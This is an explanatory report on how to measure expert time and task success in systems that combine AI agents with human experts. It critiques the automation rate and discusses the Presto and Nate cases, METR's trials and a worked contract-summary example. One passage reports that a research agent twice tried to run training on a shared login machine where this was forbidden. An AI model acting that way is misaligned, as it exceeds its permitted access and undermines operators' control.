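# Measuring What Human Experts Add to AI Agent Systems

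## How experts and AI agents are combined

An AI agent is software, built around a large language model, that plans the steps towards a given goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company database. Many organisations now give agents work that trained staff used to do, and keep some of those staff available to answer questions, check results or take over when the agent gets stuck. These organisations pay for both the agent and the staff.

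Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no settled meaning. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. Under both definitions, the software does the task itself. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) likewise excluded tools that only auto-complete code when they interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. This distinction matters for measurement because, if the software can produce a finished result without help, one can measure how good that result is, and therefore what a person adds to it.

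An expert is someone qualified to do the task or to judge whether it was done properly, such as a lawyer for contracts, a clinician for insurance approvals, or a senior engineer for code. Knowing about AI is a separate qualification. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) treated the two separately, asking 1,500 workers about tasks in their own occupations and 52 AI specialists about what agents could do.

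### Why the expert's time matters

Teams usually build agents to save expert time. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed systems. Higher productivity was a motive for 80% of those who answered, and fewer human task-hours for 72%. Yet 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Several teams also reported that the cost of running even the most expensive models was negligible compared with the cost of expert labour. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the survey's percentages as fixed, but whatever the exact figures, the hours experts spend on an agent have to be subtracted from the hours it saves them.

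Agents have since become much busier. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in the company's sessions waiting for a person. Anthropic is an extreme case because it has rebuilt its own work around these agents, and it has a commercial interest in how they are seen because it sells them. Still, the shortage of human attention would probably show up first at a company like this.

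Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presents the need for humans as either a bottleneck on productivity gains or a force multiplier. It could easily be both within one firm. A lawyer might spend ten minutes correcting an AI-generated summary that would otherwise have gone out wrong, then ten more reading one that was fine.

An agent's accuracy without help is a poor guide to how much expert time a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from READY, a method for measuring how much human oversight a system needs. The results cover two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

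Including an expert in the process does not establish that the expert is useful. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that designers rarely ask whether a given system makes proper oversight possible. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but they are surely right on the first point, because a sign-off box on a form shows only that someone was assigned to review the work.

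### What an expert can do during a task

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 397 test tasks for agents that work with people, sorts human input into three channels.

- **Clarification** supplies information the agent needs before it commits itself. Which of these two drafts is the signed contract?
- **Feedback** evaluates or corrects something the agent has already produced, whether a plan, a draft or a finished answer. The summary leaves out the termination clause.
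- **Control** settles whether, how or by whom an action gets carried out. The lawyer refuses to let the summary go to the client, or takes over and writes it herself.

Either side can start an exchange through any of the channels. The agent may ask which draft was signed, or the lawyer may notice the wrong file on the screen and say so unprompted. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, uses nearly the same division into information, feedback and control.

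A remark's channel depends on its effect, not its wording. "Do not send that message" is control if it stops a message about to go out, whereas a complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback. Wu and colleagues apply the tests in a fixed order: anything that decides whether an action goes ahead is control, anything else that judges existing work is feedback, and only what remains can be clarification. Keeping the channels separate is useful when counting successes, because they help in different ways. A short answer at the start can save an hour of misdirected work, while a veto may be the expert's most valuable contribution even if it doesn't increase the number of tasks completed.

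Real systems usually combine the channels. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its user can give feedback by editing the plan before the agent starts and by checking the final answer against a summary of how the agent reached it. The user can also exercise control by taking over the browser midway or approving an irreversible step such as a payment. For example, someone buying museum tickets might change the plan so that the agent prefers the museums' own websites to resellers, do some of the clicking when the agent struggles, and then authorise the purchase.

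Experts therefore work with an agent before and during a task as well as after it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who set limits for the agent before giving it a task, planned jointly with it, watched it run and reviewed what it produced. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings describe heavy users at one well-resourced company better than they describe developers in general. Still, a timesheet that recorded only the final review would have missed three of these four kinds of work.

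In Wu and colleagues' tasks, people played by a language model improved the results of most of the agents tested. Some of these people were domain experts or safety reviewers, but others were customers who knew their own booking details. A customer who tells the agent which cabin to book helps it without any expertise, so an improvement from that kind of help is not a reason to hire a specialist.

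### The main designs

Whoever builds an AI system decides how much an expert does in it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined jobs. They describe five roles for the user, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), drawing on interviews at 58 companies, found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it, which suggests that firms do better to choose a design than to add an agent to the existing one.

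Under full review, an expert checks every output before it goes out. This is the most cautious way to use an agent's finished work, but it gets expensive. *ProofAgent Harness*, a 2026 paper on testing agents before release, describes human review of every transcript and tool call as slow, inconsistent and costly. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, states in its guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals.

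Escalation means handing a task, or a question about it, from the agent to an expert. The automation rate is the share of tasks the agent completes without an expert. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two triggers for escalation, checkpoints that developers set in advance for particular actions and requests that arise while the agent is running, for instance when its behaviour looks unusual or its costs accumulate. AWS recommends pausing only high-risk operations for approval, setting a time limit for the reviewer, and having a substitute if the reviewer is away.

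The expert sees only the cases selected for review, so an agent error that nothing flags never reaches them. This makes a low escalation rate hard to interpret. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a cost model for mixed teams, uses an escalation rate of 1% to 3% for coding agents, taken from usage records. It assigns the higher figure to less capable agents on the expectation that they will escalate more. They may, but a weak agent could also escalate rarely because it doesn't recognise its own failures.

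*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) puts the trade-off into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost of a case is

$$C = c_A T + (c_H - c_A) N_H + \lambda E_A$$

where $T$ is the expected number of decisions in the case, $c_A$ the cost of a decision the agent makes alone, $c_H$ the higher cost of one it escalates, and $N_H$ the expected number it escalates. $E_A$ is the expected number of wrong decisions among those the agent keeps, and $\lambda$ the penalty for each. Giving the agent more freedom lowers $N_H$ and tends to raise $E_A$, so the best setting depends on how costly an error is compared with an expert's attention. Notice that the penalty falls only on the agent's errors. The formula treats whatever the expert decides as correct, which is convenient for the mathematics and untrue of experts.

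In a sampled audit, the agent releases everything and an expert later examines a random portion. The expert's role is close to that of Feng and colleagues' observer, who follows the agent through its activity logs. An expert who audits one contract in twenty can repair at most one in twenty, so the audit has little direct effect on quality. But it provides an estimate of how often the agent is wrong, which may be reason enough to change the agent or move to a stricter design.

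In the last design, the expert leads and the agent assists. The expert, whom Feng and colleagues call the operator, plans the work and makes the judgements, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. They recommend this design for high-stakes work that demands a lot of expertise, and for people still learning a skill. It uses the most expert time of the four because the expert is present throughout.

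### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues devised a five-level scale for how much human involvement a task needs:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: agent and human are equal partners and outperform either alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

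Shao and colleagues stress that different tasks suit different levels and that a higher level is not a better one. When they asked workers how much collaboration their own tasks would need, H3 was the most common answer in 45.2% of the 104 occupations. That number calls for caution because the definition of H3 includes a result, that the pair beats either party working alone. The workers gave their opinion of what their tasks would need, and whether such a pair would do better was not tested.

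Wu and colleagues adapted the scale into experimental settings labelled A1 to A5. At A1 the agent cannot contact a person, at A3 it can use all three channels, and at A4 the human can also step in unasked. The same number can therefore describe what a task requires or what a system permits, and the two may well differ. Neither version measures how much time a person spends, so a lawyer who spends six minutes reading each summary and one who spends thirty could be at the same level.

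### A running example: 1,000 contracts

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A firm has 1,000 contracts to summarise, and a summary counts as a success only if it is correct. The example assumes that the firm can find out afterwards which summaries were correct under each of five designs, which is rarely possible in practice.

| Design | Expert's part | Correct summaries | Expert minutes |
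|---|---|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | None | 700 | 0 |
| Agent with a retry | None; the agent makes a further attempt without expert feedback | 760 | 0 |
| Escalation | Handles 300 referred contracts at 15 minutes each | 880 | 4,500 |
| Full review | Reviews all 1,000 summaries at 6 minutes each | 900 | 6,000 |
| Expert alone | Writes all 1,000 summaries at 40 minutes each | 950 | 40,000 |

Under escalation, 285 of the 300 referred contracts end up with a correct summary, as do 595 of the 700 that the agent releases by itself. An expert minute is one minute that a qualified person spends on the agent's work, including reading, waiting, answering, reviewing and repairing. In the last row, where there is no agent, it is a minute spent on the task. The retry row shows zero because a retry uses computing power but no expert time. Experts make mistakes too, so even the last row has fewer than 1,000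 correct summaries.

A firm choosing between these rows needs to know whether working with an expert produces more correct summaries than the agent could produce without one and, if so, whether the gain is worth the time.

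## The automation rate: what it counts and what it leaves out

A firm that wants to know whether its experts' time is well spent will probably look first at the automation rate, because its software may already record it. A task counts towards the rate only if no expert handles it before its output is sent, so in the contract example the rate is 70% under escalation.

Reading a summary counts as handling it, even if the lawyer approves it unchanged. If lawyers review every summary, the automation rate is therefore 0%, no matter how rarely they change anything.

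Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, define the rate as a probability. Suppose a firm has a rule, written $\pi$, for deciding whether to release the agent's answer or send the task to an expert. The automation rate $r(\pi)$ is the probability that the rule releases an answer on a fresh task. They write $b(\pi)$ for the probability that it releases an answer that falls short of the expert's standard. The error rate among released answers is then

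$$e(\pi) = \frac{b(\pi)}{r(\pi)}$$

The 700 summaries the agent releases under escalation include 105 wrong ones, so $r = 0.70$, $b = 0.105$ and $e = 0.15$. Software can log $r$ without anyone opening a summary, but someone competent has to check the summaries to find $b$ or $e$.

### Measures that resemble it

Banks and insurers have long used the straight-through processing rate, the share of transactions that run from submission to settlement with no manual work. This rate covers a whole process, whereas an automation rate may cover a single step. If an agent summarises every contract unaided but a clerk then types each summary into a database, the automation rate for summarising is 100% and the straight-through rate for the whole job is 0%.

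Call centres track containment, the share of contacts that end in the automated system without reaching a member of staff. This includes both callers who get an answer from a chatbot and callers who give up and hang up. Someone who gives up, rings again the next day and gives up again may well be counted twice.

The human intervention rate is the share of tasks in which a person steps in. It equals 100% minus the automation rate when both count the same people and the same actions, but often they don't. Full review raises the number of correct summaries from 700 to 900, so the lawyers must correct at least 200. If they correct only those, and the firm counts only corrections as interventions, it can report that 80% of summaries needed no intervention, although a lawyer read every one.

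### The Remote Labor Index

AI researchers also use "automation rate" to mean the success rate of an agent working alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the percentage of freelance projects for which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a professional's.

The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, collected 550 projects and kept 240, including some from other sources. The projects include architecture, 3D modelling, video, audio and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

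The agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver finished work. Evaluators compare its work with the professional's on a three-point scale. A 1 means a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work, a 2 means the client would accept it and it meets the brief as well as the professional's version, and a 3 means it is better overall than the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects scoring 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes but found that work could satisfy the listed items and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Three evaluators judge each result by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement, according to the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

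When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the leaderboard with 15.8%, followed by the same company's Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported that this score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing.

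Better models probably explain only part of the rise. The launch tests capped spending at $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the newer results, Fable 5 had $150 per project and up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. No person took part in that loop, so it resembles the retry in the contract example.

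If the automation rate counts projects completed without an expert, an agent that delivers all 240 projects unaided scores 100%, even if clients would accept only 15.8% of the work. For the contract agent working alone, the corresponding figures are 100% and roughly 70%. A vendor's claim of 95% automation could refer to either measure, so comparing it with the benchmark requires knowing which one the vendor means.

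The benchmark measures what an agent can do without an expert. To tell what the expert adds, a firm also needs to know what the agent can do with one, and the benchmark has no arm in which people help. It also excludes projects that require contact with the client, so agents get no credit for asking a good question. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the benchmark to go along with real usefulness, but they consider its tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI had automated a profession. Newer models still seem to fall short of professional work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

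### Why firms like the measure

Checking whether work is good enough is expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, tuning it until it matched the human result of 3.3% for a group of older models. The same judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that did not match it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it.

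The system records whether each task went to a person, so an automation rate based on expert handling needs none of this. A dashboard can show the total every morning.

It also tracks labour cost, at least while the design stays the same. If each referred contract takes a lawyer 15 minutes, the expert minutes $M$ for $N$ contracts are

$$M = 15\,N\,(1 - r)$$

If a person spends 15 minutes on each contract that isn't automated, 1,000 contracts at an automation rate of 70% require 4,500 minutes of work, and each further percentage point saves 150 minutes. A finance department can budget from these figures without knowing anything about contracts.

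The automation rate does not track expert time across different designs. Full review and lawyers working alone both have an automation rate of zero, but full review takes 6,000 expert minutes and lawyers working alone take 40,000. A firm that switched from writing every summary by hand to reviewing the agent's drafts would save 85% of its lawyers' time, while its automation rate would stay at zero.

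The link also weakens when tasks differ in size, because the rate gives a five-minute job the same weight as a week's work. In the Remote Labor Index, the average project cost $633, about three times the median, so a minority of expensive projects makes up much of the value. Mazeika and colleagues report both the share of projects each agent completes and their dollar value. A firm whose tasks vary widely in size should probably do something similar.

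### The rate set against the results

In the contract example one can put the automation rate next to the outcome it is supposed to stand for.

| Design | Automation rate | Correct summaries | Wrong summaries no expert saw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 100% | 700 | 300 |
| Agent with a retry | 100% | 760 | 240 |
| Escalation | 70% | 880 | 105 |
| Full review | 0% | 900 | 0 |
| Expert alone | 0% | 950 | 0 |

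As the automation rate falls from 100% to 70% to 0%, the number of correct summaries rises from 700 to 880 to 900. The retry adds 60 correct summaries without changing the rate. A manager who chose the design with the highest automation rate would therefore choose one of the two designs with the most errors.

Perhaps that manager would accept the errors to save the lawyers' time, which is a reasonable goal. But the automation rate isn't useful for making that decision, because it would be the same if the lawyers contributed nothing. If the agent drafts the same summaries in every design, it gets 700 right alone. Under escalation it releases 595 of those, so 105 of the 300 drafts it refers to the lawyers are already correct. If the lawyers signed all 300 without reading them, the firm would end up with the same 700 correct summaries. The automation rate would still be 70%, because it measures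 only how often the agent releases a summary without referring it to a lawyer.

### How the rate can rise while the work gets no better

An agent can raise its automation rate by asking for help less often. Suppose the firm tells it to refer fewer contracts, and it releases its own summaries for a random half of the 300 it used to refer. The automation rate rises from 70% to 85% and the lawyers' time falls by half. But the lawyers would have got about 142 of those 150 contracts right and the agent gets about 52 right, so the total number of correct summaries drops from 880 to 790. Nearly a quarter of the summaries the agent now releases are wrong.

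Cho and Sun prove a general version of this for systems in which one component proposes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it. The system releases the first answer that scores at least $s$ and sends the task to an expert if none does so within $m$ attempts. For a stricter threshold $s' \geq s$ and a longer limit $m' \geq m$,

$$r_m(s') \leq r_m(s) \leq r_{m'}(s)$$

Lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts can therefore raise the automation rate but never reduce it. The error rate among released answers may rise or fall, because the additional answers can be more or less accurate than the earlier ones. For instance, a verifier might accept a financial answer that uses the wrong reporting year. An engineer can always raise the automation rate by loosening a setting, provided some tasks still go to experts and the agent's answers can pass the looser test.

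The firm can also raise the rate by giving the agent easier tasks. Suppose it sends 200 of the 300 difficult contracts straight to the lawyers. The agent still releases 700 summaries, but now out of 800, so the rate rises to 87.5%. The same people do the same work as before. There may be good reasons for sorting contracts this way, but the higher rate is not evidence of a better agent.

Outsiders will find this kind of selection hard to spot. They can't correct for it on the Remote Labor Index by treating tasks that take people longer as harder, because the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate there does not fall as human completion time rises. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled professional but beyond the models it tested, while those models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

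The automation rate also leaves out repair work, which can fall to another department. An account manager may notice that one of the 105 wrong summaries released under escalation has the wrong renewal date, and rewrite it. If all 105 were found and each took 40 minutes to redo, the time a lawyer needs to write a summary from scratch, the repairs would take 4,200 minutes. That would nearly double the 4,500 expert minutes the legal department records, but the department would still report an automation rate of 70%.

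### Presto and Nate

In each of those cases the firm might be misleading only itself, but some companies have given outsiders automation figures that left out the people doing the work.

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. It told investors that the system had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that these rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). The units at that customer's restaurants ran on another company's technology. In the units that ran on Presto's own technology, software transcribed the diner's speech, workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the transcript and entered the order, and the software spoke the confirmation.

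The first version of Presto's own technology needed one of these off-site workers for every order. A later version, on trial from June 2023, needed one for about 70% of orders. If their help counts as human intervention, the automation rate was zero at first and about 30% in the trial. Presto's figures were too high even by its own narrower definition, which counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In December 2023 it disclosed that restaurant staff had stayed out of 85% of orders on average, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%.

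In October 2022 a senior Presto executive advised colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. Three months later another objected that Presto was telling investors about accuracy above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to commit further violations.

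The shopping app Nate promised to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against its founder, Albert Saniger (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that AI handled everything except certain unusual cases, while the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. He allegedly raised more than $40 million. Saniger pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

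Prosecutors say that Nate had a dashboard measuring its automation, and that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. If they are right, Nate had an accurate measure, and an investor would have needed to see it. At Presto, the problem was the published figure itself, and an investor would have needed to ask whose interventions it counted. In both cases, a useful check is to ask for the hours that everyone spends on a task, including contractors and suppliers' staff.

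### Contained calls that may not be resolved

Customer service has a different difficulty, because a contained call may involve no hidden worker and still leave the caller's problem unsolved. In The Senior Citizens League's *Social Security Announces Service Improvements, But Questions Remain*, Martin O'Malley, a former commissioner of the US Social Security Administration, suggests that the agency may count a call as answered even if the caller gets "run around the barn three times by a chatbot" and then cut off. This is one critic's allegation, published on an advocacy group's website without a count of such calls.

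The gap is better documented for waiting times on the same phone line. The agency's inspector general found that callers who stayed on hold in June 2025 waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The agency's "average speed of answer" for that month was 13.3 minutes. Much of the difference arose, the radio station KFGO explained, because the agency counted callers who immediately asked for a callback as having waited zero minutes, when they had waited an hour and 51 minutes for the phone to ring.

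The Social Security Administration responded with a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), which pointed out that the audit had found its published metrics accurate. They were accurate by the agency's own definition, but Nextgov/FCW noted that officials had used "average speed of answer" and "wait time" interchangeably.

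People can make the same mistake with containment by assuming that callers who did not reach staff got an answer. Waiting times can't be used to determine how often chatbot users leave without one. A company could find out by checking how many contained callers contact it again about the same problem within a week or so, and asking a sample of the rest whether they got what they needed.

### Maximising the rate under an error limit

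There is a good defence of the automation rate, which is that a firm can fix the quality it requires and then automate as much as that allows. Cho and Sun set the problem up in this way:

$$\max_{\pi}\; r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(\pi) \leq \alpha\, r(\pi)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of wrong answers that the organisation will tolerate among those it releases without review. Whenever the rule releases anything, the condition amounts to $e(\pi) \leq \alpha$. If no rule that releases answers satisfies this condition, every task goes to an expert and the automation rate is zero. Before deployment, experts mark the agent's answers on pilot tasks, and these marks are used to choose the rule.

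To see why this is a sound aim, write $h$ for the experts' error rate on the tasks they receive. The error rate of the whole system is

$$E = r\,e + (1 - r)\,h$$

Under escalation the lawyers get 15 of their 300 contracts wrong, so $h$ is 5% and $E = 0.70 \times 0.15 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.12$, which matches the 120 wrong summaries in the example. Since $E$ is a weighted average of $e$ and $h$, it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the firm keeps both at or below an acceptable level, a higher automation rate saves expert time and can't push $E$ above that level. However, $h$ may rise as the agent takes over the easier contracts and leaves the lawyers with the hardest ones.

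The firm's decision depends on the error limit it sets. If it accepts errors in at most 5% of released summaries, the escalation design's 15% error rate is too high, and the firm must find a stricter rule or go back to having lawyers handle everything. If it accepts up to 20%, the escalation design meets the limit, but the agent alone, with a 30% error rate, does not.

A 20% limit would also catch the agent that stopped asking, because about 24% of its released summaries were wrong. It would count the errors that account managers repair, provided the firm checks the summaries as they were when released. It would not catch the firm that sent 200 hard contracts elsewhere, because the 700 released summaries would be unchanged. To rule that out, the firm has to fix the set of tasks in advance and keep all of them in the denominator, as Cho and Sun do by defining the rate over every task that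 arrives. The limit would also miss a case like Presto's unless the definition of handling covers everyone who does the work, wherever they are.

The defence removes the measure's main attraction, because establishing $e$ requires paying experts to read summaries that the firm had hoped would not need reading.

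## Task success per expert minute

If a firm has to pay experts to check released work anyway, it can ask more directly what it gets for their time. The simplest answer is a ratio,

$$\text{success per expert minute} = \frac{S}{M}$$

where $S$ is the number of tasks completed to standard and $M$ is all the expert minutes spent on the whole set of tasks. The firm has to decide what to count in $S$ and in $M$, and it also has to allow for what the agent would have got right by itself.

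### What counts as a success

A summary in the contract example is either correct or not, but most work has several requirements. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Freelancers in each field wrote 5 to 20 criteria per job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Other freelancers then judged the work against these criteria, which gave two scores. The completion rate counts a job only if the work meets every critical and important criterion. The rubric score is the share of all the criteria that the work meets.

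Suppose a summary has to get ten things right and gets only the renewal date wrong. Its rubric score is 0.9, but it counts as zero towards the completion rate. Ten such summaries would add up to nine successes on the rubric score, although the firm might not be able to send any of them to a client. The completion rate therefore seems better for deciding how to spend expert time. It leaves out some useful work, since a lawyer who improves a summary from four correct items to nine has saved the next person some trouble, so it makes sense to report the rubric score as well. Neither score captures everything a client cares about, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria favour things that are quick to verify over taste and polish.

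The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate. If the lawyer who reviews the summaries also decides whether they are successes, every summary she approves will count, and full review will appear to produce 1,000 correct summaries instead of 900. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, proposes an independent audit of the finished work from both workflows by someone who doesn't know which workflow produced it. The auditor's time is spent on measurement, so it stays out of $M$ unless the firm plans to keep auditing.

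Counting successes treats every task as equally worth doing, which can make an agent look more useful than it is. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for data that hardly matters to the project. The respondents were self-selected (about 2% of the people METR emailed replied) and gave their own estimates, some of which METR thinks are too high. A firm can avoid overstating an agent's usefulness in this way by fixing the list of tasks before anyone knows which ones the agent will do, or by weighting each task by its value.

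### What counts as an expert minute

Expert minutes are easiest to miss when the expert appears to do nothing. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) left an agent to design an image-recognition network. The agent submitted around 150 training jobs over about ten weeks. Their published record of human interventions, which they describe as complete, has nine entries, from issuing the research brief to closing the programme.

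An appendix adds to that record one to two hours a day of passive oversight during active phases, when people watched for failures and got the agent moving again. Without the appendix, the humans might seem to have spent only a few hours on the project. If the active phases totaled 50 days, the oversight took 50 to 100 hours, far more than the 18 hours that the nine interventions would have taken at two hours of preparation each. People had reason to watch the agent, which twice tried to start training on a shared login machine where this was forbidden and sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones. Safdar and Saadeldin do not claim that their arrangement was cheaper than a human researcher.

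Waiting is harder to classify. If a lawyer watches while the agent finishes a draft, that time counts as expert minutes. If she works on another client's file instead, that time doesn't count toward the agent's task, but the time she needs to refocus afterward does. Answering twenty one-minute questions takes 20 minutes, but if she also needs five minutes after each one to get back into what she was doing, the total is two hours.

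*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) recommends tracking the number of context switches, the length of uninterrupted work periods and the time people need to regain context, as well as labour hours. It proposes measuring human attention per accepted change, which is roughly the inverse of success per expert minute. It also warns that such tracking can become surveillance, and recommends using aggregated records or voluntary reports where these are sufficient.

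When one person runs several agents at once, the firm should count each minute once. An hour spent supervising three agents is 60 expert minutes, not 180. METR (2026) followed this rule when it analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff using the coding agent Claude Code. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window once if the person had typed at least one message in it, however many sessions were open. This method takes little extra work because the transcripts already exist. It is also rough, since a five-second reply counts as ten minutes, while half an hour of reading code without typing a message may count as nothing.

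When work is repaired after release, it is most important to use the same cutoff for counting successes and minutes. The firm can judge the summaries at release and exclude both the repair minutes and the successes that result from repairs, or judge them later and include both.

This upkeep may take up a good part of the time saved. In Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, workers said AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week making it usable, including 2.3 hours supplying context and 2.2 supervising output. HR Dive reported that the survey covered 6,000 full-time digital workers in the US, the UK and Australia. Glean sells workplace AI software, and both figures are the workers' own estimates.

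A firm can check whether an agent saves expert time by dividing the human work the agent requires by the human work the same task takes without it. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) defines burden as a ratio of this kind, in which 0 means no oversight and anything above 1 means the agent has created more work than it removed. In the contract example, the burden is 4,500/40,000, or about 0.11, under escalation and 0.15 under full review.

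### Why the time has to be recorded

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

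The programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before the tasks, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers in this trial also reported their own times, but they did so task by task, usually with a screen recording running. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take were fairly good, with correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the difference AI made. So an expert's own timesheet may be good enough for calculating $M$ if she fills it in as she goes, but her opinion of how much time the agent saves her is not.

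Becker and colleagues labelled the activity in 84 hours of usable screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

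The 19% figure is the typical proportional change in time per task. Success per expert minute depends on total hours, and a few very slow tasks strongly affect that total. When Lijo re-analysed the same data using total hours, the increase was 24%, so the programmers finished about a fifth fewer tasks per hour with AI. The study included only 16 programmers, and under Lijo's preferred method for small samples the interval around the 19% just includes zero. The slowdown is therefore less certain than the programmers' misjudgement of AI's effect, because their beliefs differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points.

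The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because by then many programmers did not want to work without AI.

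Some programmers refused to take part in METR's trial. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to refuse. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks for which AI was likely to save the most time, and METR believes the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. Some programmers also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent was running.

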